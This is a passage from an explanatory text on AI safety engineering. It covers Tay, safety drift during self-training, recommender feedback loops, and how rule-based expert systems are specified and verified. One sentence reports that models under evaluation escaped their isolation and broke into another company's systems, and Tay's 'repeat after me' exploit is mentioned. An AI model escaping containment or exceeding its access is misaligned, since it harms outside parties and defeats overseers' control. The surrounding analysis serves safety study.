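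It is less clear how much of the damage came from learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), in the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, gave one explanation, reporting that Tay would repeat a message if a user wrote "repeat after me". A single production rule could do this without any learning, by posting whatever follows "repeat after me" at the start of a message. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* adds that Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive messages of its own. Learning after its release may explain those later messages, but so might material that Tay had absorbed earlier.

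Tay is better evidence about testing than about self-modification. Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested it under various conditions. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot used by some 40 million people in China. None of this prepared Tay for hostile users on Twitter, and freezing it wouldn't have filled the gaps in testing.

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that updating can do harm. Shao and colleagues let two versions of a language model continue training themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they generated. Every 10 steps, the researchers measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. Safe responses trended downwards, although the training was about programming and nobody was attacking the models.

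A gradual decline like this is hard to catch. Suppose a reviewer compares each version with the one before and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point. If safety falls by half a point at each of 20 checks, every version passes, yet the last is 10 points less safe than the original release. The reviewer would catch the decline by comparing every version with the original release.

### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

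A recommender retrained on its users' choices has another problem, because its recommendations influence those choices. Suppose a shop sells heaters A and B, and its recommender shows everyone the previous week's best-seller. By chance, A sells slightly more in the first week. In the second week, 50 of 100 customers buy what the recommender shows, and the other 50 choose for themselves, with 30 buying B and 20 buying A. Total sales are then 70 for A and 30 for B. The retrained recommender shows A again, although most customers who made their own choice wanted B. More weeks of data won't correct the error, because each week's sales include purchases the recommender caused. The designers could correct it by recording which customers chose for themselves and training only on their purchases.

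Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues have studied this feedback loop in simulations. Their model starts from real Amazon shopping records and listening records from the music service Last.fm. At each step, some simulated users choose items. Each user picks from the recommender's list with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a personal list made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent the user's own past favourites and 20 per cent items new to the user. At the end of each period, the program retrains the recommender on the choices made so far.

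The group's first results, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), suggested that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the finding about individual variety. Higher adoption rates appeared to go with more varied individual choices when measured only at the end of each simulation. But when the group held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, individual variety fell with every recommender and on both datasets. Demand also often became more concentrated, depending on the recommender and the market.

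The simulated users' personal lists also change over time and partly repeat the users' past choices, so retraining may not account for the whole decline. The revision still matters for anyone who tests an updating system, because even researchers studying the loop misjudged from a snapshot which way behaviour was moving.

Less varied shopping does little harm, but a similar loop in medicine could be serious. The hospital program from the first section doesn't refer anaemic patients with a normal spleen, because only 40 of the 895 in its records had the disease. Once the program is in use, nobody investigates such patients, so their records show no disease. After another 895 of them, the program's estimate of the risk falls from about 4 per cent to 40 / 1,790, or about 2 per cent. The disease is as common among these patients as before, but the records now appear to support the decision not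 to refer them.

### Where each benefit comes from

People claim at least four safety benefits for expert systems with fixed rules: repeatability, stable behaviour, tests that stay valid and a bounded set of actions. Not all of these benefits come from fixing the rules.

Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output, which helps investigators reconstruct an accident. It comes from holding everything in E(K, T, s, x) constant and doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the rules. A frozen model is just as repeatable if its designers turn off any randomness in how it produces output. An updating system can also reproduce an old result if it saves a copy of itself with each decision.

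Fixing a system's rules also keeps its behaviour stable over time, as does freezing a learned model. But a fixed system can still become outdated. If a safety standard has changed since last year, for example, a fixed heater recommender will keep applying the old one until someone edits it.

Banning self-modification keeps only some test results valid. If engineers have checked the output for a particular patient, that result holds as long as the whole system stays the same. The error rate can still change, because it also depends on which patients arrive. In the hospital's original records, 60 of the 100 patients with the disease had an enlarged spleen, so a frozen version of the program would miss the other 40. If patients start coming in earlier in the disease, when only 30 in 100 have an enlarged spleen, the unchanged program will miss 70 in 100. Narrow scope helps, because engineers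 have fewer changes to watch for when a program takes few kinds of input. Readable rules also help, because a doctor who sees that the program's answer depends entirely on the spleen can predict which change in patients would matter.

When a program can take only a few actions, the reason is mostly its narrow scope. R1 could edit an order and print diagrams, so a mistake could lead to nothing worse than a bad order. The hospital program can only recommend investigation or not, however often it updates its counts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models undergoing evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into another company's systems. Developers normally hold parameters fixed during evaluation, but fixed parameters don't limit what a capable program can do with the access it has.

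Readable rules make the limit easier to check. A reviewer can list everything a rule base can do by reading the "then" part of every rule. Nobody can get such a list from a neural network's parameters, but a reviewer can still list the outputs and tools its designers connected to it. Fixedness also matters, because the program must not be able to extend its own access. Lenat's protected meta-level similarly kept EURISKO from altering its own scoring while its heuristics kept changing.

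### The case for learning

A fixed system repeats an error until someone corrects the rules. If a rule base mishandles a situation that comes up ten times a week, and its owner releases a new version every 13 weeks, it can make the same mistake 130 times between releases. If the people who receive the bad advice work around it instead of reporting it, the rule may never change.

EURISKO, a learning system, corrected one of its own mistakes without a programmer having to notice it. It had tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version appeared relevant much more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of these only some of the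 time while it recorded their results, then kept the ones that worked.

EURISKO also adapted when the game's rules changed. The Traveller organisers rewrote them for 1982 to remove the loopholes, which made many of the program's best designs illegal or useless. A fixed program that reproduced the earlier winning fleet would have failed, but EURISKO reused the more general heuristics it had learned, designed a very different fleet and won again.

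These successes depended on conditions that many safety-critical uses lack. Lenat writes that automated discovery requires, among other things, a program that can simulate experiments or carry them out directly. EURISKO could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes, and a bad fleet wasted only computer time. A hospital may not discover a missed disease for months, and a failed experiment there can harm a patient.

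Designers can also let a system learn without letting it change itself in use. Engineers collect new cases, retrain the model or rewrite the rules, test the result against the original release and then freeze it again. Changes take somewhat longer to reach users, but each is reviewed before it takes effect. How often to release depends on whether repeating a known error for a few more weeks is worse than introducing an unknown one. If an error could kill someone, neither may be acceptable, so the operator also needs a way to switch off the faulty function immediately, without waiting for a corrected rule.

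## How is safety specified for a rule base?

A program fails when it departs from what its users require, so nobody can identify a failure without knowing the requirements. In 1988 Rushby wrote that AI software generally had no written requirements. Developers often began with a loosely defined task and kept adjusting the program, with no stated objective for judging when it was finished. Almost any advice could look reasonable at the time, and the error might emerge only at an autopsy or when mechanics took an engine apart.

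Rushby accepted part of this as unavoidable, because people can't predict everything they will want from a system that develops through experiment. He proposed separating the requirements that developers can state precisely from those they can't.

### Three kinds of requirement

- Service requirements cover everything that doesn't depend on expertise, such as input formats, speed and explanation facilities. Engineers can specify and test these as they would for any other software.
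- Desired competency is how well the system should perform, usually in comparison with human experts. One of Rushby's examples is to diagnose faults in a machine as competently as the factory's own experts.
- Minimum competency is how badly the system may perform. It has much in common with a safety specification.

For the anaemia program, a service requirement might be to accept haemoglobin results in grams per litre. The desired competency might be to agree with specialists in 95 cases out of 100. The minimum competency might be never to recommend iron alone to a patient with an enlarged spleen. A program could be accurate enough to achieve the desired competency and still be unsafe because it falls below the minimum.

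Developers can sometimes measure desired competency precisely. Rushby describes a test for a program that diagnoses electrical circuits. Engineers put faults into a mathematical model of the circuit, give the program the resulting symptoms and compare its diagnoses with those faults. But a high score doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, argues that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?"

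### The aircraft-loading planner

Rushby's main example is AALPS, an expert system that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Crews sometimes drop these loads by parachute, so they have to move heavy equipment inside the aircraft during flight. The desired competency is a nearly optimal plan, which is hard even to define. The minimum competency is a plan that keeps the aircraft in trim, or balanced within certain limits, at every stage of unloading. Rushby suggests that a second program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

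In an invented example, an empty aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and balances at a reference point. It carries an 8-tonne vehicle and a 4-tonne vehicle, one 4 metres in front of that point and the other 4 metres behind it. The crew move the rear vehicle to a ramp 10 metres behind the point and drop it, then do the same with the front vehicle. The centre of gravity must stay within 1.5 metres of the reference point.

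To find the centre of gravity, the checking program multiplies each weight by its distance behind the point (negative if it is in front), adds the results and divides by the total weight:

| Stage | Light vehicle at the rear | Heavy vehicle at the rear |
|---|---|---|
| Before unloading | −0.31 m | 0.31 m |
| Rear vehicle on the ramp | 0.15 m | 1.23 m |
| Rear vehicle dropped | −0.67 m | −0.36 m |
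| Front vehicle on the ramp | 1.67 m | 0.91 m |

Both plans are equally close to balance at the start. But with the light vehicle at the rear, the aircraft exceeds the limit once the heavy vehicle reaches the ramp (8 × 10 / 48 = 1.67). A requirement that covered only take-off would have allowed this plan.

Checking a plan takes a few lines of arithmetic, but showing that it is the best plan is much harder. The planners would have to agree whether "best" means the fastest unloading, the fewest flights or something else, and then rule out every alternative. Twenty vehicles can stand in a line in about 2.4 billion billion orders. The trim requirement, a hard constraint like those in recommenders, avoids this comparison because the checker can apply it to one plan at a time, using a quantity defined by physics.

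### The threat classifier

A minimum competency requirement is harder to write when nobody has an independent way to recognise a correct answer. Rushby's example is a program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile. Its rules contain everything its developers know about telling the two apart, so the developers have no separate specification to check its answers against.

They can still specify some answers that would be badly wrong. Rushby suggests a rule that the system must classify an aircraft as hostile if it has locked its fire-control radar, which aims weapons, onto you, whatever the other evidence suggests. This requirement is precise, but it covers only aircraft that have locked on.

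It also prevents one error at the risk of another, because the program must classify a friendly aircraft as hostile if its crew locks on by mistake. That may be acceptable in a decision aid, but it could kill the crew if the program launches missiles autonomously.

### Writing a safety property

A safety property states something that the program must never do, whatever input it receives. For a program that recommends drugs, one such property is that if a patient's record contains an allergy to a drug, the program never recommends that drug to the patient. In symbols, with p for a patient and d for a drug:

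∀p ∀d: RecordedAllergy(p, d) → ¬Recommends(p, d)

Here ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The property covers every possible patient record, including combinations that no tester has tried. Tests can disprove the property by finding a single counterexample, but even a thousand successful tests don't prove it, so engineers need other methods to do that.

The wording also matters. Suppose a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillin, and the program recommends amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. If the program compares only the names, it satisfies the property and may still cause a severe reaction. A better version uses c for a class of drugs and ∧ for "and":

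∀p ∀c ∀d: RecordedAllergy(p, c) ∧ BelongsTo(d, c) → ¬Recommends(p, d)

A program that never recommends anything satisfies both versions, so the specification must also require the program to do something useful, such as recommend a suitable treatment or refer the patient to a doctor.

### Invariants on internal states

The allergy property concerns only the program's output. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the program passes through, including the states of working memory between rule firings. In Rushby's example, the program must never classify a radar track, even briefly, as belonging to both a ship and a plane.

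A brief error can matter because other rules may act on it before it is corrected. Suppose one rule adds "recommend amoxicillin" to working memory, and a later rule finds that the patient is allergic to it and deletes the recommendation. The final advice is safe, but if a third rule sends each new recommendation straight to the pharmacy, it may have ordered the drug before the deletion.

Engineers can exclude this sequence with the invariant "working memory never contains both a recommendation for a drug and a recorded allergy to it". An invariant must be true when the program starts, and no rule firing may make it false.

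### Why soundness is not enough

An inference method is sound if it draws only conclusions that follow from its premises. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, recommends logic for medical systems partly because users can then trust that each conclusion follows from the knowledge base. He adds that this doesn't guarantee that the knowledge base is medically correct.

John Fox, a cognitive scientist who developed medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, focused on this problem in his research. *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes "intrinsic" safety, which concerns the integrity of the knowledge base and the program, from "consequential" safety, which concerns the effects of the advice. It argues that a knowledge base with no demonstrable errors can still produce unsafe advice, because knowledge of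 a field like medicine is incomplete. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Fox and Thomson, 2003) notes, for example, that advice may overlook an unusual combination of conditions or a local shortage of resources.

Fox (1990) argues in *Safe expert systems* that a decision depends not only on inference but also on the costs and benefits of each action and on how much information is needed to choose safely. The anaemia program might correctly infer that a patient needs iron, but whether to wait for a spleen examination before treatment depends on the risks of waiting and of treating immediately.

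### Hazard rules that act during use

Fox's remedy was to give the program explicit knowledge about hazards to apply while making decisions. His group developed the approach in the early 1990s in a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). One result was OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow the treatment plans, or protocols, of cancer trials. A clinic could have as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each, and the margin between an effective dose and a life-threatening one was usually small.

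Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994), in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, analysed written protocols and consulted clinical and pharmacy staff. They then wrote general safety rules and described four in detail:

| Purpose | Rule, in simplified form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a hazard | If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, add a compatible action that helps to avoid it | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting |
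| Warn of misuse | If giving a necessary treatment incorrectly is hazardous, warn the user | Infuse piroxantrone slowly because of the risk of seizures |
| Avoid making a hazard worse | Don't combine a necessary treatment with an action that aggravates its hazardous effect, if there is a safer alternative | Avoid the antibiotic gentamicin during and immediately after treatment with cisplatin |
| Preserve the treatment's benefit | Don't add an action that makes a necessary treatment less effective, if the action is unnecessary or replaceable | Avoid aspirin with interferon-α2a |

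Suppose a doctor adds gentamicin to a plan that includes cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. The program checks the rule about making hazards worse as follows:

1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan.
2. It can damage the kidneys, which is potentially hazardous.
3. Gentamicin makes this damage more likely or more severe.
4. Another antibiotic could treat the patient without this effect.

All four conditions hold, so the program should reject the change and suggest a safer antibiotic. OaSiS applied the last two rules in the table as integrity constraints, which are conditions that a database must satisfy after every update. These constraints could therefore catch unsafe changes that doctors made to the program's recommendations.

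General rules also save work. Suppose ten chemotherapy drugs can damage the kidneys and twenty other drugs can make the damage worse. To cover every pair, the developers would need either 200 specific rules or one general rule and 30 facts, one for each drug's effect.

Under condition 4, the rule doesn't apply if gentamicin is the only antibiotic that would work, even though the risk to the kidneys is the same. This may be right, because an untreated infection could kill the patient, but the developers should then add another rule that warns the doctor to monitor the kidneys.

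OaSiS's early rule format also couldn't represent the order of actions. Doctors give taxol before cisplatin, for example, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. Hammond and colleagues were experimenting with a logic that could express time, permission and obligation. OaSiS had not yet had its first field evaluation, so their work shows how to express the safety rules but not how much harm the rules prevent.

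Fox and Subrata Das developed the approach further in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) says the book combines software engineering with PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying programs that make decisions and manage plans of care. Fox and Das chose logic because it could provide some guarantees of quality for software that would affect patients. They also discuss hazard management, which is still needed even with those guarantees.

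Fox and Thomson later proposed a process for developers. It starts with a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for ways using the system could cause harm. Each hazard creates an obligation that the design must meet, and the developers test whether it does. Some programs would also have "guardian" functions that monitor use, flag unusual events and intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard. The effort would depend on which of four risk levels the program was in. The highest would include programs that might recommend a drug the patient should not have, and the lowest would include those with no identifiable effect on patients' health.

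### Why suppliers did not adopt active safety management

Fox was disappointed by how little suppliers used these methods. In a 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, *John Fox on AI safety*, he said he had naively expected AI developers to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies. He said suppliers concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and that safety testing was expensive and might reveal that a product was less effective than its supplier claimed. He thought many developers were confident that the worst cases wouldn't happen, or that someone else would be responsible if they did. He concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation.

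This is one researcher's explanation for the limited use of his own methods, and he didn't support it with a survey of suppliers. The methods may also have discouraged adoption. Fox and Thomson acknowledged in 2003 that rigorous software engineering was difficult, that few people had the necessary skills, and that the extra cost could reduce the incentive to develop clinical products.

### Unlisted hazards and incorrect data

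Like the heater recommender's constraints, a safety property covers only the hazards that someone included. General rules partly overcome this limit. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes Hammond and colleagues' "safety axioms" as a way to handle unforeseeable hazards. The kidney rule, for example, can catch a dangerous pair of drugs that nobody listed as a pair. But if nobody has recorded that a new antibiotic can aggravate kidney damage, condition 3 won't hold, and the program will allow the combination.

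The allergy property refers to recorded allergies, so it protects an allergic patient only if the record is correct. *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* includes data completeness among its measures of safety, along with errors and system quality.

Missing data can be easy to overlook in a partly complete record. Lucas describes a common convention for findings that can have several values, such as a patient's symptoms. If the record lists no symptoms, the program treats them all as unknown, but if it lists some, the program treats the rest as absent. Under the same convention, if a record listed only a latex allergy, the program would treat penicillin as safe for that patient. Lucas notes that little is known about when it is medically acceptable to assume that unlisted findings are absent.

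A stricter property would let the program recommend a drug only if someone had recorded that the patient was not allergic to it. This would guard against missing entries but not false ones, and it could delay treatment for an unconscious patient whose allergies nobody knows.

Incorrect data can also cause the aircraft check to pass an unsafe plan. Suppose the heavy vehicle is at the rear and carries 2 tonnes of unrecorded ammunition. The checker calculates a centre of gravity of 1.23 metres when the vehicle reaches the ramp, but the true figure is 1.56 metres, which is outside the limit. The designers could require plans to remain safe even if each vehicle's weight is wrong by up to 10 per cent. This plan would still pass, because the error is 25 per cent. The crew would have to weigh the vehicle to discover the danger.

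## How is a rule base checked, and what do the checks miss?

Engineers check a rule base by examining the rules without running them, which is called static checking, and by testing the program on sample cases. A static check can cover every possible case. Some static checks don't need a specification, because two rules that contradict each other are suspicious whatever the program is for.

### The ONCOCIN dosing table

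ONCOCIN was a rule-based program that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer day clinic on patients in experimental treatment protocols. While writing its rules, the developers also wrote a program to check them for errors. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that this program is generally believed to be the first tool of its kind.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, work through the checker's results for seven rules. The rules set the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, when a patient receives it as part of a drug combination named CVP. They depend on three conditions:

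- whether the patient's blood counts are high enough for a full dose
- whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy or a later one
- whether this is the first cycle since the patient had significant radiation treatment

Each of the three conditions has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. The checker listed all eight and looked up which rules applied to each. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

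| | Blood counts | Cycle | First since radiation | Rules and doses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Adequate | First | Yes | Rule 80: 250 | No problem |
| C2 | Low | First | Yes | Rules 67 and 667: 250, reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
| C3 | Adequate | First | No | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | No problem |
| C4 | Low | First | No | None | Missing rule |
| C5 | Adequate | Later | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | No problem |
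| C6 | Low | Later | Yes | Rule 600: as rule 82. Rule 69: the same, but reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | Adequate | Later | No | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | No problem |
| C8 | Low | Later | No | None | Missing rule |

The conflict in C6 could have harmed a patient. Suppose the previous dose was 240 and the patient's blood counts are low enough that the dose should be three quarters of normal. Rule 69 gives 180, but rule 600 doesn't take blood counts into account and gives 240. ONCOCIN stopped once a rule supplied a dose, so the dose would have depended on which rule the engine tried first.

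In C4 and C8, ONCOCIN had no rule for a patient whose low blood counts called for a reduced dose. The checker drafted the missing rule for C4 in English and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

The redundancy in C2 was harmless at the time because both rules gave the same dose, but they would conflict if an editor later changed one and overlooked the other. In a program that adds up evidence, as MYCIN did, duplicate rules can also do immediate harm by counting the same evidence twice.

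Rule 76 also matches C1 and C5, where it gives a different dose from rules 80 and 82. The checker correctly reported no conflict, because the developers had labelled rule 76 as a default and the engine tried defaults only after all the ordinary rules had failed. Without that label, the checker would have raised two false alarms, so a checker needs to account for how the engine chooses among rules.

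During ONCOCIN's development, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. Both the specialists and the engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

However, not every gap needed a rule, because the checker flagged every combination without one, including impossible combinations. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a revised version of the paper, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples. Discussing one meaningless combination did lead the team to see that several yes/no conditions were really different values of a single condition.

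### How fast the table grows

A table for n yes/no conditions has 2ⁿ rows. Three conditions need 8 rows, ten need 1,024, twenty need about a million and thirty need about a billion. If each condition can take v values, there are vⁿ rows.

ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its developers had divided the rules by drug and treatment, and the checker made a separate table for each group. Other rule bases don't divide so neatly. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules. More than 90 per cent of the rules in each drew conclusions about the same item, so one table would have held nearly all of them.

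Car makers face far larger tables. In a talk, Sinz (2006) described one position in the Mercedes E-Class assembly where the choice among 27 parts depended on 135 options. A full table would need up to 2¹³⁵ lines, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰. No computer could write it out, so engineers need ways to reason about the rules without listing every case.

### The anomalies CHECK looked for

Comparing rules in pairs is much cheaper. A rule base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so even 570 rules make only 162,165 comparisons. In the mid-1980s the aerospace company Lockheed built a program named CHECK that relied heavily on such comparisons. It looked for anomalies, which are patterns that suggest an error. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, list ten kinds, shown here with invented examples:

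| Anomaly | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rules | Same conditions, same conclusion | Two copies of "if anaemia, give iron" |
| Conflicting rules | Same conditions, opposite conclusions | "If anaemia, give iron" and "if anaemia, do not give iron" |
| Subsumed rule | Same conclusion, but one rule has extra conditions | "If anaemia, give iron" and "if anaemia and fatigue, give iron" |
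| Unnecessary condition | Two rules differ only in that one requires a fact and the other requires its opposite | "If anaemia and fever, give iron" and "if anaemia and no fever, give iron" |
| Circular rules | A chain of rules leads back to its start | "If anaemia, then iron deficiency" and "if iron deficiency, then anaemia" |
| Unreferenced value | No rule covers a possible value | A spleen can be small, normal or enlarged, but no rule mentions "small" |
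| Illegal value | A rule uses a value that isn't on the permitted list | "If the spleen is big" |
| Dead-end condition | Neither the user nor another rule can supply a condition | A rule needs a bone-marrow result that the program never requests |
| Dead-end goal | Nothing can settle a question the program is meant to answer | No rule concludes anything about blood transfusion |
| Unreachable conclusion | A conclusion is neither a final answer nor a condition of another rule | A rule concludes "anemia", but the other rules use the spelling "anaemia" |

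An anomaly isn't always a fault, and the obvious repair may be wrong. Suppose CHECK reports the two iron rules in the "subsumed rule" row. The author could delete the rule about fatigue, since it adds nothing to the general rule. But the general rule may be missing a condition, such as "and the spleen is not enlarged", and deleting the fatigue rule would then hide the omission. Preece and colleagues give an abstract example in which missing knowledge causes redundancy.

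Some developers deliberately pair a general rule with a more specific one. R1 handled exceptions this way, and other programs use the general rule as a fallback. Preece and colleagues argue that a checker should still report these pairs, because they work only while the engine gives priority to the more specific rule.

CHECK would also have found no conflict between the iron rule and the spleen rule from the first section. One recommends iron and the other recommends investigation, and nothing in their wording makes these opposites. Lockheed's later checker, EVA, let experts declare which facts could not both be true, such as "male" and "pregnant". An expert could declare that "give iron" and "investigate first" are incompatible. The checker could then find every case that leads to both, but only if the expert had already recognised the danger.

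These simple checks find faults in finished systems. Preece reports that COVER, a checker he developed with colleagues, found faults in programs from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks, for problems such as illegal values and unobtainable facts, found the largest share.

Rushby suggests that the problems checkers find may show how unreliable rule bases are, though supporters cite them as proof that the tools work. If such crude tools find this many problems, deeper faults probably remain. He cites one checker that found seven problems among the 110 hand-written rules of a satellite-diagnosis program.

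### A contradiction that no pair of rules contains

Rushby gives a small example of a deeper fault. Four of its rules are enough to cause the trouble, with ∨ meaning "or" and ¬ meaning "not":

1. P ∨ Q → A
2. Q ∨ R → B
3. A → D
4. B → ¬D

Rules 3 and 4 have opposite conclusions but different conditions, so a pairwise check finds no conflict. But if Q is true, rule 1 establishes A and rule 2 establishes B, so rule 3 concludes D and rule 4 concludes ¬D.

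In an invented medical version, P means the patient has an infected wound, Q means the patient has a new kidney transplant, and R means the patient has kidney disease. A means an antibiotic is needed, B means the kidneys need protection, and D means the program should recommend gentamicin. Each rule looks sensible alone, but for a transplant patient the program recommends both for and against gentamicin.

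Rushby explains a method by Bellman and Walter that finds such faults. First, the engineer traces each conclusion back to the inputs that can produce it:

- D follows whenever P ∨ Q is true.
- ¬D follows whenever Q ∨ R is true.

Next, the engineer joins the two formulas with ∧, meaning "and", to describe every case that produces both conclusions:

(P ∨ Q) ∧ (Q ∨ R)

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its letters makes the formula true. If this formula were unsatisfiable, no input could lead to the contradiction. But it simplifies to Q ∨ (P ∧ R), which is true in five of the eight cases. In one of those five, the patient has an infected wound and kidney disease but no transplant, and still gets contradictory advice.

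Programs called SAT solvers automate this search by trying values and backtracking, as configuration solvers do. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of letters, but a solver can often rule out huge numbers of cases at once. When it finds a fault, it gives the engineer a sample patient to examine.

A safe rule base must be free of contradiction for every patient who might arrive, and engineers have to set up the solver to check for this. Rushby's rules are consistent if they are treated as ordinary statements of logic, because they are all true when P, Q, R, A, B and D are all false. But this only shows that the program is free of contradiction for a patient with none of the conditions.

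Some combinations may also be impossible in practice. If nobody could have both an infected wound and kidney disease, reporting that combination would be a false alarm. KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T Bell Laboratories, therefore separated definite contradictions from potential ones. In this example, it would report Q as a definite contradiction because the same fact produces both conclusions. It would report P with R as a potential contradiction unless an expert had declared that the two couldn't occur together.

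The checker KB-Reducer worked out the sets of inputs that could produce each conclusion. Preece reports that it took 10 hours of computing time to check 570 rules. It generated 35,000 sets in that run. In theory, n inputs could require 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs, because each input can be required, forbidden or ignored. A later version analysed seven Boeing systems, and none came close to this worst case, but the checker still needed a lot of computing.

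### A gap at one value

The same method can look for gaps in coverage. Rushby takes an example from Bellman and Walter in which rules must give a variable the value "high", "medium" or "false". They depend on a yes/no fact, A, and a whole number named v124. The rules lead to these conclusions:

| v124 | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | False | False |
| 6 | False | None |
| 7 to 10 | False | Medium |
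| 11 to 20 | High | Medium |
| Above 20 | High | High |

When A is false, one rule covers values of v124 below 6 and another covers values above 6, but no rule covers 6. The gap is easy to see in this table but much harder to spot in the original rules, which are a list of inequalities. A tester who picked a random whole number from 0 to 100 for v124 and tossed a coin for A would hit the gap about once in 200 tries.

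To find the gap automatically, the engineer writes a formula for the cases each rule covers and joins these formulas with ∨. If the rules are complete, the combined formula is true for every input. The solver searches for an input that makes it false and finds v124 = 6 with A false. Rushby ran a similar check with a theorem prover. It couldn't prove that the original rules were complete, but after he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", it proved that the revised rules were complete in a couple of seconds.

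His change is plausible, but the proof doesn't show it is right. Changing "above 6" to "6 or above" would also close the gap, and the answer for 6 would then be "medium" instead of "false". Only someone who knows what v124 measures can choose between the two changes.

### Does the program stop, and does the order matter?

The checks so far treat rules as statements that are true or false. But rules can also change or delete facts, and the result may then depend on the order of the changes. A program should eventually stop (termination), and for many tasks it should reach the same result whichever matching rule fires first (order-independence).

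Circular rules don't always prevent termination. Suppose one rule concludes iron deficiency from anaemia and another concludes anaemia from iron deficiency. Once both facts are in working memory, neither rule has anything to add, and an engine that ignores duplicate facts will stop. The danger comes from rules that undo each other's work:

- If a module has no power supply, add one to its cabinet.
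- If a cabinet is too full, remove a power supply.

In a crowded cabinet, these rules would add and remove the same supply forever.

In the 1990s Aiken, Hellerstein and Widom developed tests for both properties. They studied rules that a database fires automatically when its data change, but the idea also applies to production rules. To check termination, the engineer draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's action could trigger the second. If no path of arrows forms a loop, the program must stop, because it can't trigger the same rule endlessly. The power-supply rules fail this test because each has an arrow to the other.

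A program that fails the test may still terminate. The rule "if the dose is above 250, reduce it by 10" can trigger itself, so it has an arrow back to itself. But each firing lowers the dose, so the rule stops firing once the dose is 250 or less. A person can accept the rule after finding a quantity, like the dose here, that changes with each firing and must eventually reach a limit that stops the rule.

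Order can matter even when two rules agree about what is good for the patient. Suppose a dose starts at 300, and each of these rules can fire once:

- Cap rule: if the dose is above 250, set it to 250.
- Reduction rule: if the blood counts are low, reduce the dose by a quarter.

If the reduction comes first, the dose becomes 225 and the cap has no effect. If the cap comes first, the dose becomes 250 and then 187.5. Neither rule is false, and a check for opposite conclusions would pass both.

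To check order-independence, the engineer compares each pair of rules that could fire in either order. A pair passes if both orders always give the same result and neither rule can switch the other on or off. Comparing pairs is enough here, unlike in the search for contradictions, because if every pair passes, the engineer can turn any sequence of firings into another by swapping neighbouring steps without changing the result. The cap and reduction rules fail, so their author has to specify which comes first or combine them into one rule.

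Rushby suggests a rougher check for programs that are too complicated to analyse. The tester runs each case under every conflict-resolution strategy the engine offers and investigates any difference in the results. CLIPS has seven strategies, so each case is run seven times. A difference proves that the order in which rules fire affects the result, but the results could still agree by chance when the order matters.

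### Proving that a bag won't break

A program can be consistent, complete and order-independent and still do something dangerous. To exclude that possibility, engineers must state a safety property, such as a minimum competency requirement, and prove that no sequence of rule firings can violate it. Rushby demonstrates this with a toy expert system that packs groceries.

A bag breaks if it holds 30 pounds or more. The rules count a bag as full when it contains 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small items, or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds each, and medium and small items weigh up to 2 pounds each. Three rules add items:

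- Large-item rule: put a large item in a bag that is empty or holds only large items, if the bag isn't full.
- Medium-item rule: put a medium item in a bag that is empty or holds only medium items, if the bag isn't full.
- Small-item rule: put a small item in any bag that isn't full.

Testing every order is impossible. The shop sells six kinds of item, so orders of up to 100 items can take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ forms. The proof needs only four steps, one for the start and one for each rule:

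1. At the start, every bag is empty, so no bag weighs 30 pounds.
2. Before the large-item rule fires, a bag holds at most five large items, or 20 pounds. Afterwards it holds at most 24 pounds.
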